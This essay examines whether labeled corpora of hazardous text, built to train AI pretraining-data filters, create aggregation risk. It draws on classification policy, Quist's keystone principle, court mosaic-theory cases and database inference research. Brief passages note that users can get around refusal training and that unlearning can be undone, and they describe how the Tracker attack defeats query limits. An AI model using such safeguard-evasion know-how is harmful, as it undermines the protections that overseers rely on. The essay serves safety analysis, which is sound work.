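# Does Compiling Dangerous Text into Labeled Collections Add Risk?

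## What are labeled collections of dangerous text, and why are they built?

A labeled corpus of dangerous text is a collection of documents that people or software have marked as hazardous or not, sometimes with a topic or a grade of severity. AI developers build these collections for a defensive purpose. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a first stage in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web. That text includes virology papers, histories of weapons programs and hacking tutorials, and a model trained on it can later explain their contents to anyone who asks. To keep a model from learning this material, a developer has to find and remove the relevant documents from among hundreds of millions. The software that does this is called a pretraining filter,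 and the labeled collection supplies the examples it requires.

Developers' other safeguards work on the finished model. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users can often get around this training. They also try "unlearning", further training meant to erase a topic. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that people who can retrain a released model can quickly undo unlearning, and that filtering the training data resists such tampering better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, rates filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists its limits as high cost, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the remaining text. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety.

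### How developers make a filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) documents almost every step. The team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train language models that knew nothing about weapons-relevant biology but were otherwise normal. They started with existing labels from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. That paper introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a forget corpus, which is a set of documents on topics that researchers want a model to unlearn. The biology part of the corpus holds 24,453 published papers, and a companion set of 66,360 papers covers general biology that a model should retain.

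O'Brien and colleagues used these papers to build a two-stage filter. For the first stage, they prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the forget papers, choosing terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then had the model recheck each term for relevance to biological risk, and they dropped terms that were too common in general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them, 91.58% of the pretraining text, passed with no further check. This stage comes first because matching words against a list takes very little compute.

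The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that takes a text and returns the probability that it belongs to the hazardous group. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labeled documents, of which they counted 67,517 as hazardous. Experts chose only a fraction of the hazardous documents. The hazardous group consisted of 15,231 papers from the forget corpus, 45,801 rewrites in which an AI model had recast a paper as a lecture, an exam or an article, and 6,485 documents from the pretraining text that Llama had classified as hazardous. The other 130,667 documents were harmless examples from a similar mix of sources. The team used rewrites because the expert labels covered almost nothing but scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture transcript or a news story.

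The trained classifier then scores each document that the keyword list has caught. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold, and this choice matters a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a threshold of about 1%, so even a faint suspicion was enough for removal. When they raised it to 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Their "strong filter" skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of 409,935,485 documents, or roughly 34.5 million. The largest removal in the study therefore relied on a word list alone, without assessing what any document meant. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model. The main expense is the human judgment at the start. Li and colleagues put the cost of developing their test questions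 at over $200,000.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar project without any expert-labeled text to start from. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One matched text against a list of names that warrant caution. Another used a "canary" model specialized in harmful documents. If the canary predicts a text much more easily than an ordinary model does, the text is probably harmful. The best performer was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content. It reached an F1 score of 0.96, where F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect. Running a model that large over all the pretraining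 text would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller one, fine-tuned on labeled examples, that scored 0.94.

Those scores deserve some suspicion because they come from a test on synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents to test on, so they had Claude write harmless answers to ordinary science questions, and had a version of it without the usual refusals write harmful answers to the WMDP questions. The prompted classifier scored highest on that test. But adding it as a second check on real pretraining text made the filter worse, and the resulting model did slightly better on the WMDP questions than a model trained with no filtering at all. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The filter they finally chose lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. This removed a third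 of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that with imperfect labels, a developer must either leave some dangerous text in or throw useful text out. More accurate labels ease both problems, which is a large part of why developers would want real documents with expert labels. Developers also have reason to want finer labels. A hazardous passage often sits inside an otherwise harmless document, so removing the whole document wastes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explores removing individual words or word fragments instead. Labels for such a filter have to mark the sensitive passage itself, so labels that work better for the filter also show a human reader more precisely where the dangerous text is.

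### What is left over afterwards

A filtering project leaves several bodies of text behind, and discussions of their danger go wrong when they run them together.

The labeled training set is the smallest and most concentrated collection. In the Deep Ignorance project, about a third of it is hazardous examples, and the rest are harmless ones chosen for contrast. Anthropic's synthetic version avoids gathering real papers, but the company has a model write answers to weapons questions and keeps them in one place. The list of cautionary names is also a small collection.

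The set of removed documents is far larger, and a much smaller share of it is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a mixture of papers and web documents. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous. Random samples of what the two-stage filter removed include a study of gene regulation in hepatitis B patients, a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting commercial software from copying, and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Most of the scientific papers removed are ordinary biomedicine, public health and virology. The team didn't measure the error rate on the actual training data, because labeling enough of it would have taken a huge amount of work, but it considers the rate of false alarms likely to be high. So nobody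 knows which of the 34.5 million documents are dangerous. Anyone hoping to use them as a guide to weapons would face much the same problem of separating dangerous text from harmless text that the filter was built to solve, though in a body of text about a twelfth the size.

Unlearning researchers produce forget corpora and test questions. The WMDP test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. (The version that O'Brien and colleagues used has 1,273 on biology.) Its biology forget corpus includes the papers that the experts used to write their questions. For the computer-security corpus, the team gathered passages from a public code-hosting site by keyword, had a language model rate each from 0 to 10 for how much usable detail it gave on offensive operations, and kept only those rated 9 or 10. These ratings are severity grades,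 and the filter selects the passages that an attacker would find most instructive.

To filter dangerous prose, someone has to make a labeled collection, because no ready-made catalogue exists. Filters for models that learn from genetic and protein sequences can instead use categories that biologists drew up long ago. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

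It is hard to tell from outside how many companies hold collections of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they did it, how much they removed, or how well it worked. OpenAI has disclosed a little more than most. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and it filtered their training text by reusing the weapons filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. A filter can outlast the model it was made for, and if the company also keeps the labeled examples behind it, it has to guard them for years.

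Developers' 2026 disclosures add little information about these collections. Meta lists training data filtering among the protections for its model Muse Spark. OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking of illegal content, but not weapons-related text or the size of any labeled set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and for sexually explicit and similar content, and says future training will use filters tailored to individual harms. If Beam's developers build those filters, they will need examples of those harms, as will any other company that builds similar ones.

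### Why the builders hold some of it back

The people who build these collections evidently think that gathering the text could itself do harm. Li and colleagues wrote that building a dataset of sensitive information directly "would increase the attack capabilities of malicious actors", and cited two papers on information hazards in biology. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The term covers anything from a published password to a recipe for a poison, and isn't specific to collections.

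Li and colleagues used proxy text, which is related to hazardous knowledge but judged safe enough to use in its place. They looked for three kinds of material: research that comes before a dangerous step, questions close to the edge of what is sensitive, and single components of a larger attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. It removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them private. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Li and colleagues also did not share the keyword list behind the corpora or the record of which question came from which paper. Li and colleagues argue that the biology material they did publish is unlikely to add much risk, partly because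 even a person with little skill could find much of it through routine online searches.

Proxy text must be close enough to the hazard to stand in for it but far enough away to be safe. Li and colleagues checked the closeness with two language models, which scored about as well on the 122 private questions as on the public biology questions. Their scores on both sets fell together after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions measure what they should, although two models are not many. It is weaker evidence about whether the public questions are safe or dangerous, because scores on the two sets can track each other simply because anyone who has studied the field knows both sets of answers, even if nobody could learn one set from the other.

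O'Brien and colleagues worked only with existing proxy material and published their models and filtering code, but "in an abundance of caution" they did not release the text that their filters had removed. (Someone with the code and the original web text might be able to rebuild much of it.) This looks backwards compared with the WMDP release, in which the forget corpus, chosen by experts for its relevance, is available to researchers who register. The text O'Brien and colleagues withheld is some 1,400 times larger, and much of it covers unrelated topics such as oil prices and basketball. The paper does not explain what the caution was about. One possible defense is that the forget corpus consists of published papers on topics that specialists had considered, whereas nobody has read more than a small fraction of the removed web text, which may contain something more dangerous than proxy material.

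The documents were already public, so a forget corpus of published papers or a collection of discarded web pages adds no new documents to the world. Any added risk must come from gathering them. Aggregation hazard is the risk that a collection carries beyond the risk of its items left where they were. For any given collection it may be large or zero, and it can arise in two different ways.

A collection may reveal something that its items do not reveal separately. Suppose that a factory's orders for steel, power cable and cooling pumps are each in a different public file. Someone who read them together might work out what the factory is for, which no single order shows. Even a person who already had every item could learn something by combining them. Or a collection may only save work. A thief could find every unlocked bicycle in a city by taking a long walk, and a list of them would spare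 him the walk. Such a collection saves a lot of work for a person who does not know where to look and very little for one who does.

A labeled corpus is hard to place in this division because the papers were already public but the labels are new. The labels record a few specialists' judgments about which papers matter, which had not been written down before. They reveal something to a reader who could not have made those judgments unaided, and save other readers a search. Neither Li and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues say which kind of harm they had in mind, and their precautions fit both.

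## When does classification policy treat a compilation as more sensitive than its parts?

Officials who guard military secrets faced the problem of harmless parts forming a harmful whole long before AI developers did. The US government sorts its secrets into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Everything else is unclassified. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for this system. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation, meaning an orderly gathering of existing items in one place, even if the items are unclassified. The compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that qualifies for classification in its own right and that the individual items do not already reveal.

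To be classified, an association must meet the same conditions as any other information. The government must own, produce or control it. It must fall under one of eight listed subjects, the last of which is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. An official with classifying authority must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Under the order, officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and they must leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

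The implementing rule, *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets staff mark a compilation as classified by following guidance that an authorized official has already issued. If the compilation reveals something new that seems to deserve classification, staff must refer it to an official authorized to classify new information.

The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), described it as the source of the classification rules. Its sentence on compilations also appeared in the previous order, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in a post about the US Navy. In July 2008, the Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilation because its networks held so much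 data. The federation called the policy disputed and open to misuse because it depends even more on subjective judgment than ordinary classification does.

Section 1.7(e) therefore applies only to a collection that reveals something its individual items do not. The mosaic theory is lawyers' name for the idea that a collection can reveal more than its parts. If a collection only saves an adversary six months of library research, officials cannot classify it under this rule.

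### The keystone principle

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the K-25 nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought even this exception was a mistake. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991), he argued that officials should never classify a mere collection of unclassified items. He later reworked the report into a chapter with the same title, which remains a very thorough treatment of the question.

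He starts from what nuclear officials call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret so that all its parts are unclassified. If a secret drawing were cut up like a jigsaw puzzle and every piece were unclassified, anyone could collect the pieces and put the drawing back together, so at least one important piece has to stay secret. It follows that if officials have judged every piece correctly and none needs protection, no arrangement of the pieces can reveal a secret. If an arrangement does seem to reveal one, officials misjudged a piece and should classify it.

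The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear program, stated in a 1958 bulletin quoted by Quist that "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." A bulletin from the following year shows that the Commission recognized that totals could be sensitive. One shipping record might reveal only a trivial quantity of material, while many records together could reveal a total worth hiding. The Commission's solution was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. People on both sides of this dispute therefore accept that a collection can reveal more than any one item in it, but they disagree about whether to classify the collection or some of the items.

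The Commission had earlier taken a different position. In a 1950 letter, it told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of Secret documents if someone could work out Top Secret information by combining them. Quist cites the letter as an example of improper classification.

His reasons for protecting individual items rather than the collection are mostly practical. An adversary can gather unprotected items without stealing anything, so classifying the finished collection costs money and stops nobody. It also damages the system's credibility, because people who see officials protecting what obviously can't be protected take other classifications less seriously.

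The argument also depends on the reader being an expert. According to Quist, officials deciding whether to release an item should assume that whoever receives it is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released on the subject. A compilation adds little for such a reader, who has in effect already made one. The assumption makes sense for a rival state's weapons laboratory, but not for a novice who doesn't know which papers exist. Novices are a major concern for people who filter AI training data.

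### Gathering and judging

Quist applies the rule that unclassified parts make an unclassified whole only to what he calls true compilations, which a clerk with no knowledge of the subject could prepare. His examples include a township map drawn from public land records, a table of road distances between cities, and an alphabetical directory made from an unsorted file of names. These are useful because they are complete and well arranged, but they contain nothing that was not in the sources.

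Other compilations contain added value, meaning information that the compiler contributes. The compiler may use expert judgment to pick the reliable items from a larger set, as the editors of a handbook of chemical data do, or may comment on the accuracy of each item, as the writer of a review article does. Officials should treat this contribution like any other new information and classify the compilation if the contribution is secret by itself, or if putting it next to the existing material makes either secret.

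The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, published similar guidance and gave two examples of an added factor. One is that the information is complete for its intended purpose, and the other is that the compilation represents an official evaluation. Quist quotes this guidance to support his rule, but the first example is hard to reconcile with it. A clerk can produce a complete list just by gathering every item. If completeness can be secret, then gathering alone can sometimes create a secret, contrary to his rule.

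He finds further support in trade secret and copyright law. A manufacturer can't claim a trade secret in a string of common workshop practices unless the combination is unique, and an author can copyright the selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts. Lawyers in both fields also made protection depend on the compiler's judgment, but their purpose was to decide what a compiler deserves to own, whereas classification is supposed to prevent harm to other people. A list of every house whose owners are away in August would help burglars even though it shows no originality.

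### How many silos make a secret?

The Defense Department's 1982 regulation said that officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, but that "in unusual circumstances" the combination might add a factor that required classification. Some classification guides went further and based the decision on quantity. For certain materials used to secure communications, a single inventory report was unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of a facility's holdings was classified.

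Quist asks whether "substantially complete" means 75% of the total, 85%, or 99%. He repeats a puzzle that E. Smith published in a professional journal in 1982, in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say how to classify 23 locations, or 498, or 499. The vagueness also causes a procedural problem, because a junior employee who picks a number to apply the guide is deciding what is secret, which only designated officials may do.

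This puzzle shows that a rule based on quantity is a bad instruction for the person classifying documents, but it is a weaker argument against the whole practice than it looks. Many sensible rules have no exact cutoff, and the lack of one between 23 silos and 498 doesn't show that one silo and 500 deserve the same treatment. The keystone principle has a counting problem too. If the full set of locations is secret, officials must classify some of the individual ones, but the silos are all alike, so it is unclear which ones or how many. Under the 1959 bulletin, staff had to classify "enough" records, and someone still had to decide how many that was.

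A committee reviewing the Defense Department's secrecy practices had made the same criticism in 1956. It was led by Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, and its other members were four senior retired officers. The committee cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as part of an "attempt to do the impossible", namely to keep secret what could no longer be withheld. Quist finds this conclusion especially notable because the members were highly capable and had long experience with classified information.

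Quist also suggests why the two departments' policies differed. Defense officials marked each paragraph of a document separately, and someone judging a paragraph in isolation can easily miss what it reveals when read with the others. They needed the compilation exception to correct these mistakes later. Energy Department officials did not mark nuclear documents this way, so they were more likely to notice such connections at the start. Quist admits that this is an oversimplification. It is still plausible, and if it is right, the exception partly serves to correct officials' errors in judging the pieces.

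### Does saved effort count?

Officials sometimes classify scientific measurements that any competent laboratory could repeat, so that an adversary has to spend substantial money and staff time to get them. The same reasoning would seem to apply to compilations. Quist considers a rule that officials should classify a compilation if making it took substantial effort and an adversary would need about the same effort to make its own. His measure of "substantial" is a guideline of 15 person-years, which officials used when they considered what to declassify from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb.

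He rejects the rule, arguing that the principle about scientific data covers only effort that takes scientific or technical skill, not patience alone. A compilation that took such skill contains added value, and officials can already classify it on that basis. Copyright and trade secret law again support this distinction. Most US appeals courts held that hard work alone doesn't earn a compiler copyright, although a minority of decisions protected the compiler's labor.

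This is the weakest part of Quist's case. If the aim is to make an adversary use up resources, it shouldn't matter whether fifteen years of work is done by chemists or by clerks. His better objection, made elsewhere, is that an adversary can do the work if it wants to. But an adversary could also repeat the laboratory measurements, and officials classify those anyway to delay it. Quist doesn't explain why delay justifies classification in one case but not the other.

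### Adding up the damage

Quist also offers a numerical argument that no quantity of unclassified items can justify a classification. The three levels of classification correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, one Secret item 100, and one Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item does no damage by definition, so it scores 0, and any number of unclassified items still adds up to 0.

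A different rule applies to items that are already classified. If 100 Confidential items each do 1 unit of damage, the set does 100 units, as much as a single Secret item, and officials should treat it as Secret. The items have to be different, because a hundred access codes to the same computer system do little more damage than one. Quist considers this rule sound in theory but too awkward to use. An employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50. The employee would then hold 110 units' worth, enough to count as Secret, without having opened a Secret document.

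In the unclassified case, the zeros do all the work, and they come from a definition. Calling an item unclassified means that no official expects describable damage from its release. Nobody has measured the damage and found none. Suppose that an item really does 0.01 units. An official would round that down to nothing and release it, and 100 such items would do as much damage as one Confidential item. Simple addition also leaves out the damage that items do in combination. An address and a door key are each nearly useless to a thief who has only one of them. (Quist would treat the pair as a case of association, which he allows officials to classify and handles in a separate chapter.)

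He partly concedes this in a footnote in both versions of his text. The arithmetic may fail, he writes, if officials have to weigh benefits against risks before they classify something. For example, ten reports might each have a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3. Judged one at a time, every report should be released. But if all ten provide the same benefit, because each would let engineers fix the same fault, the total benefit is still 3, while the separate risks add up to 10. Releasing all ten then carries more risk than benefit, even though each decision was reasonable on its own.

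The footnote matters for published science because editors and authors judge papers one at a time, publish those with a small risk and a larger benefit, and never sum the risks across a field. The example does less to show that *compiling* is dangerous than it first seems to, because all ten reports are already out and the risk of 10 exists whether or not anyone binds them into one volume. Someone should therefore review related releases together before publication. Quist says that his other arguments still hold despite the footnote, and he is right on this point, because an adversary can collect ten published reports however the volume is classified.

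### What the courts decided

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request US government records. Agencies may withhold properly classified material, but they must release any part they can reasonably separate from it. In four cases between 1976 and 1987, American judges considered whether an agency could withhold a collection of unclassified items under the Act.

The earliest case concerned an index to technical reports prepared for the Defense Department. Officials had rewritten the titles of the secret reports so that every title was unclassified, but they classified the index as a whole as Confidential. Green (1976), in *Florence v. United States Department of Defense*, ordered the department to release each unclassified entry. Since that meant every title, the department gave up and released the entire index. Quist counts the case in his favor, but it supports him only weakly, because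 Judge Green relied on the duty to release separable parts and expressly declined to decide whether the index was properly classified.

Two years later, a judge in the same court reached the opposite result in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (Oberdorfer, 1978). Morton Halperin, a former official of the council, asked for lists of the titles of its study and decision memoranda since January 1969. No such lists existed, so the council's staff made them to answer his request and then classified them as Secret. The government conceded that releasing a small number of certain titles would do no harm. The judge still let the government withhold the lists, including the unclassified titles, because their numbering and order would show which problems presidents had turned to and when. He left open the possibility of a later request for the titles in "scrambled" sequence.

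Quist fits this decision to his rule by treating the dates and the order as added value. That is a stretch, because the memoranda were already numbered and a clerk could have copied out their titles in order, so by his own definition the compiler contributed nothing. Section 1.7(e), which came later, describes the case better because the order is a relationship among the titles that no single title reveals. One official also gave a reason unrelated to the order. She said the lists would identify the documents of greatest interest to a foreign government, which could then concentrate its spying on them. Labels on dangerous papers could similarly show readers which ones to concentrate on.

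Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, asked the Army for readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release all the ratings, partly because different people could ask for them one unit at a time and assemble the list anyway. The appeals court reversed him in 1982. It accepted the Army's assurance that officials would quickly detect any such attempt, and it gave the Army's statements "the utmost deference", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982). Meanwhile the Army had changed its regulation to make each single unit's ratings Confidential, as the keystone principle calls for.

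The last case also concerned the Defense Department's technical reports. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organization, asked for bulletins listing reports that were classified or had limited distribution. The bulletins had about 12,334 entries for 1983 alone, each unclassified. The department feared that readers could use them to trace the direction of weapons research, partly by noticing when a topic disappeared. The committee replied that a topic might disappear because the research had failed. Becker (1987), in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, found this unconvincing because a foreign intelligence service that knew a project had either failed or succeeded would still know where to look.

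Becker accepted the compilation theory but examined it more carefully than any earlier judge had. He reasoned that if the danger lies in the order of the documents, an agency can delete the dates. If it lies in quantity, the picture becomes "guessable" at some point, as a jigsaw does before the last piece is in place, and he left it to the department to say where that point was. If it lies in reports on related topics, much depends on how detailed the entries are. The two sides disagreed about the level of detail. The committee's expert had looked at four issues and found very few summaries, while the department's expert suggested that 74% of the entries had one. Becker sent the case back to settle this and to check how many of the entries already appeared in a catalog at public libraries. He noted that if they appeared there in the same form and arrangement, there might be no problem. One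 judge dissented, arguing that the summaries could not matter once the court had agreed that titles alone might reveal something.

These decisions establish that agencies may withhold compilations, but they are much weaker evidence that the compilations were dangerous. The judges deferred to officials, and Oberdorfer declined to look at the lists. No one in any of the cases gave the material to an analyst to see what could be inferred from it.

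Quist's argument also tends to blur the difference between unclassified and public information. The council's titles and the Army's ratings were unclassified, but they were kept in government files and an outsider had to ask for them, so the Army could promise to notice someone collecting them one by one. Nobody can make that promise about journal articles. As Becker recognized in asking about the library catalog, restricting the whole is much harder to justify when the parts are truly public.

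### Applying the rules to a labeled corpus

These rules do not normally bind a company that gathers published papers, because Section 1.7(e) covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons information may be different. It falls under the Atomic Energy Act, and Quist notes that the act's category of secret data does not explicitly require government control. For biology or chemistry, the rules are useful to a company only as a record of how people with long experience of secrets have thought about collections.

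The rules would apply if a government laboratory built the corpus. If a clerk there downloaded every paper that mentions a certain family of viruses, the result would be a true compilation. The keystone principle would make it unclassified, and section 1.7(e) would let officials classify it only if the set showed a relationship that the individual papers don't. The Defense Department's exception would require an added factor, and the only candidate is the set's completeness.

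When experts choose and label papers for their relevance to weapons, they use the kind of judgment that Quist calls added value, so his rule that unclassified parts make an unclassified whole doesn't cover the resulting corpus. The fact that every paper is public doesn't settle whether the corpus is sensitive, because the labels might be sensitive, either alone or combined with the papers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's second example, an official evaluation, supports the same conclusion, since a government expert's label is an official opinion about what matters.

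Under section 1.7(e), the answer would vary from paper to paper. Some authors openly discuss how their work could be misused, so a label on it reveals nothing new. When only a specialist would see the danger, the label does reveal a new association, and the corpus meets the second condition. An official must still describe the damage to satisfy the first. That would be hard if all 24,453 papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget corpus carried only the same "hazardous" label, and easier if a severity grade singled out a few dozen.

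When the Army found that its collected ratings were sensitive, it classified the individual ratings. This keystone remedy can't be applied to papers that have been in libraries for years. If a corpus of those papers turns out to reveal something dangerous, only the labels and the selection of papers can still be protected.

Oberdorfer's scrambled list suggests a way to protect some collections. If a corpus mixes hazardous and harmless papers, its owner can remove the labels and shuffle the papers, so that a reader has to sort them again. This doesn't help when the corpus contains only hazardous papers, because a paper's inclusion already identifies it as hazardous.

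The remaining consideration is the effort a corpus would save. Section 1.7(e) does not address it, and Quist rejects it as a ground for secrecy. His yardstick of 15 person-years is about 30,000 working hours. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each of the 24,453 papers would need about 4,100 hours, or two years. Reading and setting aside the 66,360 general biology papers in the companion set as well would bring the total to about 15,000 hours, or just over the yardstick at twenty minutes a paper. These are guesses about a hypothetical reader, and software can do a rough version of the sorting far faster, but they suggest that a large expert-labeled corpus could represent years of skilled work. A novice could not repeat that work, but a rival state's laboratory could, and the classification rules were written with such laboratories in mind.

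## Can harmless pieces add up to a secret?

The judges who let agencies withhold compilations rarely explained how a set of harmless items could reveal a secret. Designers of secure databases had to be more precise, because they had to write rules for which questions a computer should answer. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dorothy Denning, Teresa Lunt and other computer scientists distinguished inference from aggregation by quantity, two problems that are easy to confuse.

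In an inference problem, a user is allowed to see A and B but not C, which A and B together imply. Suppose an office of five people publishes its total salary bill, $400,000, and the total for everyone except the manager, $290,000. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's pay, but subtracting one from the other shows that the manager earns $110,000. The office can protect the secret by withholding either figure. A designer might try to prevent such subtraction by having the database refuse questions about very small groups. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how to get around a limit of this kind. The user adds unrelated people to the group until it is large enough, then subtracts their contribution from the answer.

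Outside databases, inference is usually probabilistic. Suppose someone in a town of 1,000 people sends an anonymous letter. A clue that the writer plays the violin might leave 30 suspects, and a clue that the writer works nights might leave 40. If the two traits are unrelated, only about one person has both (1,000 × 3% × 4% = 1.2).

In aggregation by quantity, the pieces don't reveal any further fact when combined. Suppose a company's receptionist will give any caller one employee's telephone extension, but the company keeps its directory of 1,000 extensions confidential. Someone who knows 999 of them still can't work out the last. A thief who takes the directory learns only extensions that the receptionist would have given out one at a time. The company still has a good reason to guard the directory, because a swindler could use it to call the whole staff in a week.

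Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference* (1989) that people often misdescribed aggregation problems, and that in many of them the sensitive information was the association between items, which a designer could store and protect separately. For example, if a company's phone directory lists staff by department, a reader can count the people in the security team. To hide that number, the company can remove the department headings and keep the extensions.

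The two problems can also occur together, because some new facts, such as a person's habits, can be established only from many observations. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes a case in which police tracked a man's car by satellite for nearly a month. Anyone on the street could have seen any one of his trips, but a federal appeals court reasoned that a month of them could give the government a full picture of his life.

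Anyone who claims that harmless pieces add up to a secret should therefore be able to explain, at least to a judge in private, what C is and which pieces imply it. American courts accepted the mosaic theory without always requiring that explanation.

### What the courts protected

A much-quoted statement of the mosaic theory comes from the government's suit against Victor Marchetti, which did not involve combining harmless pieces of information. Marchetti worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1969 and had signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. After he resigned, he wrote a novel and a critical magazine article about intelligence work, and in 1972 he offered publishers another article and a book outline. The government sued, and the trial judge ordered him to show the agency anything he wrote about intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before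 releasing it.

Haynsworth (1972), in *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti*, upheld the order but narrowed it to classified information that was not already public. He relied mainly on the agreement, which Marchetti had been free not to sign. He also argued that judges should stay out of decisions about what is classified, because they do not know enough about foreign intelligence to tell when an item that seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone who knows the surrounding facts. He did not identify any set of items in Marchetti's writing that would combine into a secret. A second judge, Craven, agreed with the result but objected to a flat rule against review. He preferred to presume that the agency was right and let the author try to prove otherwise.

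The agency then reviewed Marchetti's book. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the agency demanded 339 deletions and settled for 168 after negotiating with his lawyers. The agency probably would not have dropped about half of its demands if all 339 passages had been part of a dangerous picture. It may have asked for too much at the start as a negotiating tactic.

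The image of the mosaic appears in a case about surveillance. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The NSA's MINARET operation monitored foreign electronic signals, and its SHAMROCK operation worked with the cable companies to collect telegrams entering or leaving the United States. Other agencies had given the NSA the names of about 1,200 Americans to watch for. The government refused to say whether it had acquired any of the plaintiffs' messages.

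In *Halkin v. Helms*, Robb (1978) ruled that the NSA did not have to say whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' messages. He compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" and quoted Haynsworth's passage in support, but he also described the inference he feared. If a foreign government had written to several of the plaintiffs, and the NSA admitted to having only some of those messages, the foreign government could compare the messages the NSA had with those it didn't and work out which communication lines it was monitoring. For example, if the foreign government had written to one plaintiff by undersea cable and to another by satellite, and learned that the NSA had only the cable messages, it would know to use satellite next time. Robb's argument is much better than Haynsworth's because he identifies both the pieces and the secret they would reveal.

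It is less clear that the danger was real in this case, because judges who had seen much the same secret evidence disagreed about whether the missing piece would reveal anything harmful. The trial judge had read the government's secret affidavits and heard secret testimony from the NSA's deputy director, and he still ordered the government to answer the questions about SHAMROCK. He thought congressional committees had already revealed so much about that operation that an answer could do no harm. Robb's panel read the secret material and reversed him. Bazelon, another judge on Robb's court, read the affidavits when the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, and accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief". The panel's ruling ended the plaintiffs' claims, since they could not prove an interception that the government would neither admit nor deny.

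The U.S. Supreme Court took up the theory in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). From 1953 to 1966, the CIA funded research into controlling human behavior under the code name MKULTRA. Some experimenters gave people drugs without their knowledge, and at least two people died. The program's 149 subprojects involved at least 80 institutions and at least 185 private researchers. In 1977 John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a physician, asked the CIA for the grant proposals, the contracts, and the names of the institutions and researchers. The CIA released the proposals and contracts, and named the 59 institutions that had agreed to be identified. It withheld the names of 21 institutions and all the researchers.

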